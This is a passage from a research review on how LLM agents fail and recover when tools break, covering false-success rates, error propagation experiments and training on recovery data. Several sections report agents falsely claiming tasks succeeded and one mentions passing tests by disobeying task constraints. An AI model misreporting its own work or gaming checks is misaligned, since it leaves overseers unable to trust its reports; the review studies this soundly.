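A phrase search can count an incomplete report as a false success. If a customer asks for two changes and the agent makes only one, the run fails, and the message "your order has been updated" is true but incomplete. Some of the false successes may be reports of this kind.

The rate of false success claims ranged across models from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telephone-support tasks. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage or expose false claims. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis because only one setting allowed such checks, and it contained just 15 false successes.

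His second set of runs avoids the problem of interpreting phrases. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, an agent finishes by writing either "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani looked at two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", both running on older models such as GPT-4o. These agents wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong in 1,425 cases, or 71%. The paper's headline figure is 75.8%, which is the share of failed runs with a written status where the agent wrote "success". It excludes 1,042 runs that stopped without writing a status. If those also count as failures, the share is about 49%.

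The agents claimed false success most often on the easiest AppWorld tasks, in 88% of failures compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks they tended to do so after relatively few calls, so a long run of attempts cannot be the usual reason.

In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, 32% of unsuccessful runs ended in a wrong answer, close to the 36% that Advani found on tau2-bench. The models, tasks and definitions differ too much for the similarity to mean much by itself. But Advani's results show that an agent can misreport a failure even when its tools work. Tool faults may therefore do part of their harm by causing more failures for agents to misreport.

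### Does written reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their test with agents that produced only actions, without written reasoning. The share of correct answers stayed almost the same, at 45.5%. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and honest failure fell by about as much. Fabrication increased in every model and with every fault, including from 38% to 52% with partial results.

Overall, reasoning made the agents less likely to give a wrong answer when they failed, but it did not help them solve more tasks. Kaynar and colleagues argue that writing "this result looks incomplete" gives an agent a chance to reject the data before using them. That explanation fits the results, although the experiment measured only final answers, not whether agents noticed the problem.

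Kraishan's reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 points less often than the versions without a separate thinking phase. This seems to be the opposite of what Kaynar and colleagues found, but the two experiments changed different things. Kaynar and colleagues kept the model the same and removed its written reasoning. Kraishan compared two versions of a model, which can differ in training as well as in whether they think before acting. The versions without a separate thinking phase could still write out their reasoning between calls, and his prompt told all the agents to work step by step. His experiment therefore compares two ways of reasoning and does not show what happens when an agent writes no reasoning.

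The studies also measured different outcomes. In Kraishan's data, an agent that avoided a bad value without mentioning it could count as not noticing it. Kaynar and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, scored the final answer, so they would give that agent credit.

Both findings can therefore be true: removing the only place where an agent can question a result may increase fabrication, while a longer thinking phase adds little for a model that already writes out its reasoning. The content of the reasoning probably matters too. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success in Advani's data, wrote an average of 1,274 characters of reasoning in those runs, compared with 486 for the other models. Advani found that it used this text to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. He had no runs of the same model without thinking, so the comparison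 cannot show whether the reasoning caused the false claims or only accompanied them.

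## Studies of how one error affects later steps

Researchers study how errors spread by planting one in an agent's run, or finding one the agent made, and tracking what happens in later steps. Many of these errors are the agent's own mistakes, so the findings only partly apply to broken tools.

### From two missing rows to a wrong email

The table follows the truncated database read from the sales report example through to the email.

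| Step | Result | Is the step correct in itself? | What a repair would take at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database | 12,000 and 8,500 euros | No, two rows are missing | Repeat the read |
| Add the rows | 20,500 euros | Yes | Repeat the read and the sum |
| Convert the total | 22,550 dollars | Yes | Repeat all three calls |
| Send the email | Confirmation number | Yes | Repeat all four calls and withdraw the first figure |

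The error becomes harder to see as the run goes on. After the first step, the agent could still compare the number of rows with the number it expected. The email contains only one figure, 22,550 dollars, which gives no sign that two rows are missing. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in longer tasks, where later steps reuse a wrong table or plan as if it were correct and the output is consistent but wrong. Agents in long runs also tend to patch the latest problem instead of rechecking their early assumptions.

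In this cascade, the error spreads as a wrong input. An error can also mislead the agent about what has happened. If the mail tool reports success without sending anything, the agent will stop before the job is done, even though every number is right. Past errors in the conversation may also lead the model to make new mistakes in steps that do not depend on the old ones. Correcting the total would stop the wrong input from spreading, but it might not prevent these new mistakes.

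### A wrong argument in the first call

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often one wrong input spoils the final answer in tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the agent wrote its first tool call, Gurram's software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. The tool answered the altered request, and the agent could discover the change only from the result. Because the agent's original request was valid, this is a silent tool failure from the agent's perspective, and the findings apply directly to broken tools.

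Seven models attempted the same tasks with and without the change, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs. The share of runs that failed rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. In 516 pairs, the agent completed the task correctly without the change, but in 286 of those (55%) it failed with the change. A few of these 286 would have failed anyway, since in another 47 pairs only the run without the change failed.

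The models included in the average differed widely, because some often failed to execute any tool call, which left nothing to alter. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so its error rate of about 95% both with and without the change is not evidence of robustness. Among the pairs where all the calls in the altered run executed cleanly, 186 of 277 otherwise correct tasks (67%) went wrong. This group is less comparable with the rest, because Gurram selected it by what happened after the change.

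In 157 of the 286 spoiled tasks, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 135 the answer also contained values that the correct data did not support. In others, the agent left out a required call (48), refused (39) or reported a result it had not obtained (27). A wrong input can therefore spoil a task without appearing in the answer. Even when the altered call ran without error, the substituted value appeared in only 22.1% of answers.

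The measured size of the effect depends heavily on how runs are scored. Gurram recomputed the correct tool results and checked each run against them. When three language models judged the same pairs, the measured increase in errors was only 2.5 points. The models had to compare answers with descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contain no temperature to check. Gurram also withdrew an earlier estimate of about 0.62 for the probability of propagation, because the scoring behind it had not measured propagation.

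These results come from older models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, and a prompt that did not list the arguments each tool accepts. They also do not distinguish agents that ignored contrary evidence from agents that never saw any. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though a later call exposed the error in only one. If the agent in the sales example later opens a monthly summary that gives the total as 40,000 euros, it has a chance to catch the missing rows. Without such a document, sending the wrong figure is much more understandable.

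### False confirmations and false errors

A tool can also wrongly report whether an agent's action took effect. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They froze 65 runs at the point where the agent first changed some data. They then restored each run in four versions, one for each combination of whether the change had taken effect and whether the tool reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from these versions, and the table shows how often they completed the whole task.

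| Tool's message | The change took effect | The change did not take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 48.8% | 28.5% |
| Failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

When the message was accurate, agents scored only 3.5 points lower after a failed step than after a successful one. A false confirmation lowered their scores by 17 points compared with an accurate error message.

Some agents discovered that a confirmation was false. When the tool reported success but nothing had changed, they sent the same request again in 52.7% of runs, compared with 10.4% when the change had been made. But many still failed the task, perhaps because they had already taken steps that relied on the missing change.

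The false error message resembles the timeout from the mail tool that has already sent the email, a case that most experiments avoid. In 40 of the tasks, the frozen step had added a record to a database. Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of runs after a false error, compared with 4% after a true confirmation. If the record had been a payment, the payment would have been made twice in about half of the runs after a false error. The rate after a real timeout may be lower, because the model in the experiment was explicitly told that no data had changed.

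Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models. For seven of the eight models tested so far, the confirmation was more helpful, or less harmful, when the change had taken effect. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear pattern. The experiment cannot show how often tools mislead agents in this way. In the original runs, all 72 writes that reported success had taken effect.

Researchers can also plant a false belief directly. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes adding an earlier turn in which the agent appears to have identified the wrong record as the one it needs. The researchers plant this mistake because capable models rarely make it on their own in the paper's tasks. A search tool that returned the wrong customer could create the same belief, so the method would also suit studying tool failures.

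### Noticing an old error and repairing it

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error or beyond repair. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on how quickly the agent detects an error and recovers. For example, if a contaminated run has a 5% chance at each step of becoming impossible to repair and a 20% chance of being repaired, one contaminated run in five is lost (5/25). If the chance of repair is only 2% per step, about 71% are lost (5/7).

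Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. In each run, they located the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and that kept it from completing the task. They then restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the mistake and had an agent take over. This agent received the earlier steps as its own history, with no warning that anything was wrong.

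Across six agents and six distances between the error and the point where the agent took over, the best rate of noticing the error was 44.0%, and the best rate of completing the task in at least one of three attempts was 25.5%. Recovery was therefore poor even when agents took over immediately after the error. Success from a clean start did not reliably predict recovery. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark from the beginning but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Fine-tuning a smaller model on successful recoveries made it better at both noticing and repairing errors.

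About 78% of the mistakes became visible only three or more steps after they were made, and the median delay was 17 steps. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so by then the agent could no longer see the screenshots of the original mistake.

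Comparing the distances requires some care because the benchmark's 231 test cases at distance 25 come from a smaller and possibly different set of runs than the 602 at distance 0. The collection also leaves out every error that an agent corrected by itself, which probably makes the remaining errors harder than average.

All the errors in CUA-Recovery are the agents' own decisions, such as choosing a record from the wrong year. Long delays probably also follow silent tool failures, because a wrong value saved in a spreadsheet stays there whether the agent or a tool put it there. They are less likely after explicit failures, which leave an error message in the history.

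*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) found a much smaller effect from older errors. Its benchmark contains 10,626 cases in which an agent must review a plan with several parallel tool calls, diagnose what went wrong and revise the plan. In the easier cases, the error happened in the most recent round, while in the harder ones, earlier errors had affected later rounds or new errors had added to them. The table gives scores out of 100 for diagnosis and for the quality of the revised plan.

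| Model | Diagnosis, recent error | Diagnosis, spread errors | Repair, recent error | Repair, spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82 | 81 | 41 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 76 | 55 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 72 | 71 | 58 | 57 |

All 17 model entries had lower average scores across diagnosis, repair and plan structure when errors had spread, but only by 1 to 7 points. Some of that drop may come from the number of errors rather than how long ago they occurred, since the harder cases often contain several.

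All the models scored higher on diagnosis than on repair. The repair score also drops for unnecessary changes and slow solutions, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the models understood problems they could not fix. The models completed at least 88% of the tasks at both levels.

The agents in ParaRecover had an easier job than those in CUA-Recovery because ParaRecover required them to reflect on the plan and the latest results in every round. A desktop agent isn't prompted to look back in this way, and the error may be in a file it closed 20 steps earlier.

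Most of the 14 error types in ParaRecover are mistakes in planning or in writing tool calls, but they also include timeouts. When a timeout was part of a spread of errors rather than a recent error, GPT-4o mini's repair score fell from 22 to 16, while DeepSeek-V4-flash's barely changed (53 to 52.5). These scores are the most relevant to tool failures, although a language model simulated the tools.

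### Do old errors cause new ones?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a record of past errors makes a model less accurate. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out simple instructions.

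Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why accuracy fell over time, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong totals. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gave a total of 150 when the true total was 120, and the next word was worth 7, then 157 counted as correct. This measure separates new mistakes from old ones carried forward.

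With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, both these models and the smaller ones became less accurate. Conversation length cannot explain the drop, because only the content changed. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

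Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may work on each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier thinking from the conversation. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

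The researchers also tried two remedies on models without a thinking mode:

- **Shorter context:** Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns improved its accuracy considerably. This works because the task needs only the latest total. An agent preparing a sales report might lose the manager's request or the original rows.
- **Self-checking:** Asking Gemma3 models to recheck the total in each turn helped at first. But the checks used up the available context, and accuracy later collapsed. The same instruction hardly helped Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

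The planted errors were the model's own wrong answers. A timeout message is different because it records a correct call that a tool failed to complete. The experiment does not show whether a series of timeouts would make a model less accurate. Its findings are more relevant when an agent has repeated bad tool output as its own statements.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) showed that a model's accuracy can decline on some kinds of step but not others. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, processed and numbered 400 records in each of 20 runs. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps, although it became worse at recognising records it had seen before. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each new number correctly followed the previous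 one, so the inserted error persisted without an increase in new errors. When every later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A similar reminder could correct a wrong tool result, but only if a source outside the model had the right value.

In another of Serval's tests, inserting irrelevant text before every record made the numbering fail in all 20 runs. Long error reports might affect an agent similarly, though the test used ordinary prose and false record codes rather than error reports.

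Evidence from agents at work is mixed. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 48% and 33% of the failures looked like self-conditioning. They relied on signs such as repeated mistakes, which can also occur because the original obstacle is still there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in repeated runs of Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the standard solution if the previous call had done so. This comparison controls for the model and the task, but the first departures were not randomly assigned, and one departure can make another necessary.

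*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more hopeful results. It looked at runs in which an agent had already recovered from one error and then made another. Agents corrected 56.8% of these later errors overall, 76.0% when the error was of the same type as the first and 47.5% when it was of a different type. Agents may therefore learn from having an earlier failure and its repair in their record. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that recovers once may be more capable or have an easier task, which could also explain the results.

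### Whether to clean up the record

If past errors make a model less accurate, a developer might want to remove them from the conversation. Sinha and colleagues' results with error-free histories suggest that this would help, but their task had no files or databases in which an error could remain. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when an error does remain. In AgentCE-Bench, agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and save each choice. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, changed only the conversation history, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The table shows how many of the next few empty or wrong entries the models got right.

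| History | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Error visible, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Error visible, plus a note naming the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but only the honest note helped. The rewritten history may have led the models to treat the entry as finished, but most of the loss occurred in other entries, and the researchers could not fully explain it. Most of the gain from the note came from the entry it named. A developer can write such a note only after finding the error and the correct value.

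The errors in this experiment were the agents' own, but the finding also applies to tool failures. If a program cleans up an agent's history by deleting the record of a payment that timed out, the agent can no longer see that it needs to check whether the money left the account.

### Errors that pass between agents

When several agents work together, one often sees only what another has written. If one agent read the sales database and another sent the email, the second would receive a total of 20,500 euros without the rows behind it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, model how errors spread through such groups. They run the same task with and without a planted error and measure how much each agent's input and output change. From this they estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change, then combine the estimates along the path to the final answer.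 In the simplest case, if one agent passes on 0.8 of a change and the next passes on 0.5, the answer changes by 0.4 of the original amount. Across three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents, the predicted ranking of setups by vulnerability had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent that the method singled out raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval, though some of that gain may come from the evidence itself rather than from the choice of agent. The researchers planted errors in the text of question-answering tasks and did not break any tools. A wrong tool result that one agent reports as fact could spread in the same way, but a timeout would affect the other agents only through what the first agent told them about it.

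## Training experiments with and without failures

If agents are fragile because they were trained on runs without failed calls, training on failures and repairs should improve recovery more than the same amount of training on successes. Several groups have trained agents on failures, but most changed other things at the same time. The best-controlled comparison concerns agents' own mistakes rather than broken tools.

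### Runs that GPT-5 repaired

Vuddanti and colleagues built the training data for their system, PALADIN, from ToolBench, a large collection of recorded tool-use runs. They inserted failures into the runs, cut each run off at the failure and had GPT-5 write the rest, including the repair. This produced more than 50,000 examples. The failures follow a published list of seven error types, several of which are the model's own mistakes, such as calling a tool that does not exist. The researchers then fine-tuned four open models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

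The training loss has two parts:

L = L_SFT + λ L_rec

L_SFT is the usual penalty for giving the next token of a training trajectory a low probability. L_rec is the same penalty, but it counts only the tokens that follow a "Recovery:" tag. The combined loss therefore penalizes mistakes in repairs more than other mistakes, and λ sets how much more.

When a tool fails at run time, PALADIN also searches a bank of about 55 stored failures for the most similar one and carries out the response stored with it. For an HTTP 503 error ("service unavailable"), it retries after increasingly long pauses. For a 404, it checks the address and then tries another tool. For a 403, it stops and reports the missing permission.

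The main test, PaladinEval, consists of ToolBench tasks, some with a failure and some without. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the runs. The researchers compared PALADIN with the untrained models and with agents trained on ToolBench's successful runs. The table shows the share of failures each agent recovered from.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes | PALADIN | PALADIN without the stored cases |
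|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.75% | 32.76% | 89.68% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.68% | 33.48% | 94.67% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.87% | 51.37% | 96.08% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.83% | 49.2% | 79.77% | 48.6% |

Much of the full system's large lead over the agent trained on successes comes from the stored cases. Without them, the Llama model trained on failures recovered no more often than the one trained on successes. In the other three model families, the models trained on failures still led by 29 to 40 points.

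That lead shrinks when measured by completed tasks. The next table also shows an honesty score, which is one minus the ratio of falsely claimed successes to failures, so higher is better.

| Model | Tasks completed, trained on successes | Tasks completed, PALADIN without stored cases | Honesty, trained on successes | Honesty, PALADIN without stored cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 57.4% | 57.3% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
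| Qwen-2.5-14B | 60.4% | 66.3% | 67.9% | 68.9% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 56.8% | 70.9% | 80.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 42.7% | 65.5% | 57.4% |

On Gemma, training on failures nearly doubled the recovery rate, but the agent completed no more tasks. In three of the four families, the agent trained on failures also falsely claimed success more often than the agent trained on successes.

Training on clean, successful runs taught the models too little about failures, but there is hardly any sign that it made them worse at recovering. The trained agents recovered more often than the untrained models in three of the four model families, though by only 1.5 points for AM-Thinking, and slightly less often in the fourth, Qwen. They completed more tasks in all four.

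### How far to trust the PALADIN figures

Some of PALADIN's advantage may come from GPT-5 rather than from training on failures. GPT-5 wrote the repairs, so the agents trained on them had a strong teacher that the agents trained on ordinary ToolBench runs lacked.

The stored cases may also resemble the guidelines GPT-5 used to grade the runs. Those guidelines list the expected recovery strategy for each error, and the bank supplies recovery strategies for similar errors. If the two lists overlap, an agent that looks up its response will do what the grader expects, whether or not that response would work with a real service. GPT-5 also simulated the tools, so the runs did not test the responses on real services.

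Vuddanti and colleagues also tested a baseline modelled on CRITIC, a method in which a model criticises its own output with the help of external tools and then corrects it. Their approximation uses a second model that watches for errors and has a 70% chance of access to a prepared set of recovery actions. It recovered from 76.34% of failures on Gemma, and it beat PALADIN without the stored cases in all four model families, by 8 to 15 points. The comparison is little guide to how the original CRITIC would perform, but it suggests that telling an agent what to do after an error helps at least as much as this kind of training.

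The paper also gives two figures for PALADIN's task success on Gemma, 78.38% in its main table and 87.4% in the text, so the stored cases contribute either 21 or 30 points there. It claims that PALADIN keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance with unfamiliar tools. But the scores it quotes for a test on new errors are the same as those from the main test, apart from the disputed Gemma value, so they are not separate evidence.

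The stated goal is to maximise task success minus α times the honesty score. Taken literally, this rewards an agent for claiming false successes. The training loss does not use this formula, so the mistake is probably only a wrong sign in the text.

### A control with the same number of tokens

Hu and colleagues made the fairer comparison using their desktop agents. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recovery trajectories and another on successful runs of the same workflows, with the same total number of tokens. If recovery data helped only by giving the model more practice on similar tasks, the two copies should have improved equally.

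To create the recovery data, the researchers restored the computer to a state shortly after an agent's mistake and had the base model continue with a hint that named the wrong step. If it still failed, they added the evidence that something was wrong, and then the data the mistake had affected. They kept the first continuation that passed an automatic check of the finished task, and used a stronger model when the base model never produced one that passed. They then removed the hint, so that the model learned to find the mistake on its own.

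| Training | Earlier errors noticed | Tasks completed from a clean start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

A task counts as completed here if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Training on successes raised the share of errors noticed by 3.7 points, and training on recoveries raised it by 15.3 points. This is the best evidence that successful runs don't teach everything that recoveries do, since the control rules out the amount of training and the choice of tasks as explanations. As with PALADIN, training on successes helped only a little and did no visible harm.

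The last column is more surprising because the copy trained on recoveries led by almost 11 points even on tasks that started without an error. Desktop tasks are long, and an agent that starts cleanly usually makes mistakes before the end, so it still needs to recover. The recovery data may also have been harder and so more instructive, even though both copies trained on the same number of tokens. Each recovery example began where an agent had failed, whereas many successful runs probably contained steps that the model could already perform.

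The trained model noticed more errors but still repaired few of them. When it took over immediately after one of the base model's mistakes, it completed 4.7% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 1.2% before training. Neither version completed any tasks when the takeover came 20 or more steps after the mistake.

The training carried over to other agents' mistakes. When the fine-tuned model took over immediately after a mistake by Kimi-K3, it completed 16.6% of tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. But when it took over twenty steps after the mistake, it completed only 15.2%, compared with 23.1% for Kimi-K3.

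None of these errors came from a broken tool. The experiment shows that an agent learns more about its own errors from recovery examples than from the same number of tokens from successful runs. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for timeouts and false data, but the experiment did not test this.

### Choosing which repairs to learn from

Successful runs can contain bad habits, such as the loops that Lauffer and colleagues removed from their training data. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) filtered recovery data more thoroughly for agents that work in a Linux terminal.

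They first had Qwen3.5-9B attempt terminal tasks and saved the machine's state after each failed attempt. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from that state. They told it that the attempt had failed, but not which hidden tests, so it had to work out the problem from the history and the files. They instructed it to inspect what the failed attempt had left behind, reread the task, diagnose the failure and decide which files to keep, repair or discard.

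Xie and colleagues discarded a recovery if it failed the task's tests, contained malformed messages or tool calls, broke a rule stated in the task, or repeated a failed action without a meaningful change. For the last two checks, simple rules flagged suspicious runs and another model judged them. They told this model to treat three or more repeats of a failed action as a loop, but not to count new tests after a repair or repeated checks on a service that was still starting. About 10,000 recoveries remained.

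The rule about task constraints matters because an agent can sometimes pass the tests by disobeying its instructions. In the sales report example, an agent might recover from a broken currency converter by typing in a rate from memory, although the manager had asked for that day's official rate. If the remembered rate happened to be right, the run would pass a check of the final figure.

Fine-tuning on these recoveries raised Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, from 20.2% to 25.8%. The comparison had no control trained on an equal number of successful runs, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the recoveries themselves.

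### Keeping the error but not the mistake

A model trained on a wrong tool call followed by a good repair may learn to make the wrong call too. But deleting the wrong call would remove the error that explains the repair.

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, solve this by masking the mistake, much as Lauffer and colleagues masked the learner's turns before a repair. They train small agents to analyse satellite images by writing code that calls specialised tools. Their loss is

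L = −Σ mₜ log P(aₜ | history before turn t)

where aₜ is the action at turn t. The mask mₜ is 0 if the action caused an error or broke a rule of the tool environment, and 1 otherwise. Masked actions add nothing to the loss, but they and their error messages stay in the history from which the model learns its next action.

In the sales report example with the renamed parameter, the agent asks for "month", reads that the database requires "period" and sends a corrected call. The model trains on the corrected call, with the failed call and the error message in its context, but not on writing "month". Hu and colleagues get the same effect by computing the loss only on what follows the failed part of a run, as do Xie and colleagues.

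Masking works less well when the tool is at fault. Suppose a correct database query times out twice and works on the third attempt. The mask removes the first two calls because both ended in errors, even though the second was the right response to the first timeout. The model then learns to retry after two timeouts but isn't directly trained to retry after one. When a tool silently returns half the rows, there is no error to trigger the mask, so the model trains on whatever the agent did with the incomplete data. Ouyang and colleagues keep only runs that end in the right answer, which may filter out some of these cases, but a wrong step would remain if it didn't make the final answer wrong.

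The trained agent, based on Qwen3-4B, answered 65.9% of questions correctly on Earth-Bench, a set of satellite image tasks, while the much larger Qwen3-32B answered 43.8% without this training. This result reflects the whole method, including how the agent writes code and a later stage of reinforcement learning, so it does not measure the contribution of masking alone.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own errors

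All of these training sets were fixed in advance. As a model improves, it stops making some of the recorded mistakes and starts making new ones. Reinforcement learning keeps up with these changes, but it often uses a failed run only as an example of what not to do.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a reward R. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage

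A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns such failures into new exercises. The process starts with ordinary GRPO, in which the model makes eight attempts at each task. A program then picks out every attempt with an invalid format or an imperfect tool call, adds an error message, and stores the task, the failed call and the message as a new exercise. Once enough exercises have accumulated, the model tries several times to repair each error, and GRPO compares these attempts with one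 another. The program uses the newest errors first, so the exercises stay close to the mistakes the model currently makes.

The error messages for wrong calls come from a second model, Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples. It is given both the right call and the wrong one, and is meant to describe the problem without revealing the solution. The paper gives "parameter status expects value OPEN" as an example of a message that does not reveal the answer, yet it contains the value needed for the right call. Two human raters judged that 96% of 100 sampled messages did not reveal the answer.

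The table shows accuracy on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The generic version gave the model the same general error message every time.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, generic message | Fission-GRPO, specific message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.80% | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.37% | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.75% | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

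With Fission-GRPO, the largest model's share of runs with an error that still ended in success was 5.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Success without any error rose by 1.75 points, so most of the improvement came from recovery, as the researchers intended. Fission-GRPO also scored higher when both methods had 432 updates, at 46.75% against 41.75%, so more computation does not explain the improvement.

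Most of the method's gain depended on specific messages. With the generic message, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.25 points instead of 4. Real services often return messages no more informative than the generic one, so the larger gain partly reflects help from the simulated messages in training. Two other variants of GRPO without recovery exercises reached 44.5% and 44.9%, so the method's advantage over the best alternative was about 2 points.

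The exercises also leave out tool failures almost entirely. A program selects attempts whose calls differ from the right one, so a correct call that timed out would get full marks and never become an exercise. Zhang and colleagues therefore teach a model to correct itself after an error message. This helps with a renamed parameter, but it is not clear that it helps when a service is down or a tool returns a wrong exchange rate.

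Xie and colleagues apply a similar idea after their fine-tuning stage, but restart from the actual state of the machine instead of adding a message. Each training update includes eight ordinary tasks and two that begin where a recent attempt failed, with 16 attempts at each. Their agent completed 34.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, versus 28.0% with standard GRPO. It also recovered more often from all five kinds of mistake tracked, but apart from mistakes in using commands, its recovery rate was no higher than 32% for any kind.

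The complete training also raised the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 73.3% to 93.3%. That test does not involve a terminal, so some of what the model learned was more general than recovering from terminal errors. This broader improvement probably accounts for part of the gain on terminal tasks.

Another drawback of standard GRPO is that it gives every turn of a run the same advantage. If an agent makes a wrong call, fixes it and succeeds, the wrong call gets as much credit as the repair. If it makes a good repair but later fails for another reason, training discourages the repair. Ouyang and colleagues try to prevent this by removing credit from erroneous turns in successful runs and shielding good repairs from the penalty in failed ones.

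### Training compared with advice in the prompt

Of these groups, Chen and colleagues came closest to testing training on actual tool failures. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a variant of GRPO on 937 tasks from their simulated shop, using their retry, switch and stop scenarios. The reward was highest for completing the task, with deductions for long runs and repeated calls. Four or more identical calls reduced it to zero. The researchers also had to limit how far the model drifted from its starting point, because otherwise it began repeating itself within 25 to 30 training rounds.

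They combined this training with what they call Bayesian Tool Memory, text added to the agent's prompt. It contains rules for retrying, checking and handing over, a list of tools that can replace one another, and estimates, based on counts, of how often runs recover from each error on each tool. For example, suppose the memory starts with one imaginary recovery and one imaginary failure for timeouts in the order lookup. If 11 of the next 18 runs with such a timeout recover, the estimate becomes 12 out of 20, or 60%.

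The researchers included the memory in the prompt during training. They then tested the base model and the trained model, each with and without the memory, on 402 new shop tasks in which about four calls in ten could fail.

| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Trained model | 26.4% | 40.8% |

With working tools, all four combinations passed between 63.9% and 65.3% of tasks, so neither measure reduced the agent's normal performance. When tools failed, training alone added 6.3 points and the memory alone added 16.8. Training added only 3.9 points for an agent that already had the memory, which suggests the agent learned some of the same things from both. Qwen3-8B showed the same order, with 33.3% for the base model, 37.4% with training, 39.3% with the memory and 41.4% with both.

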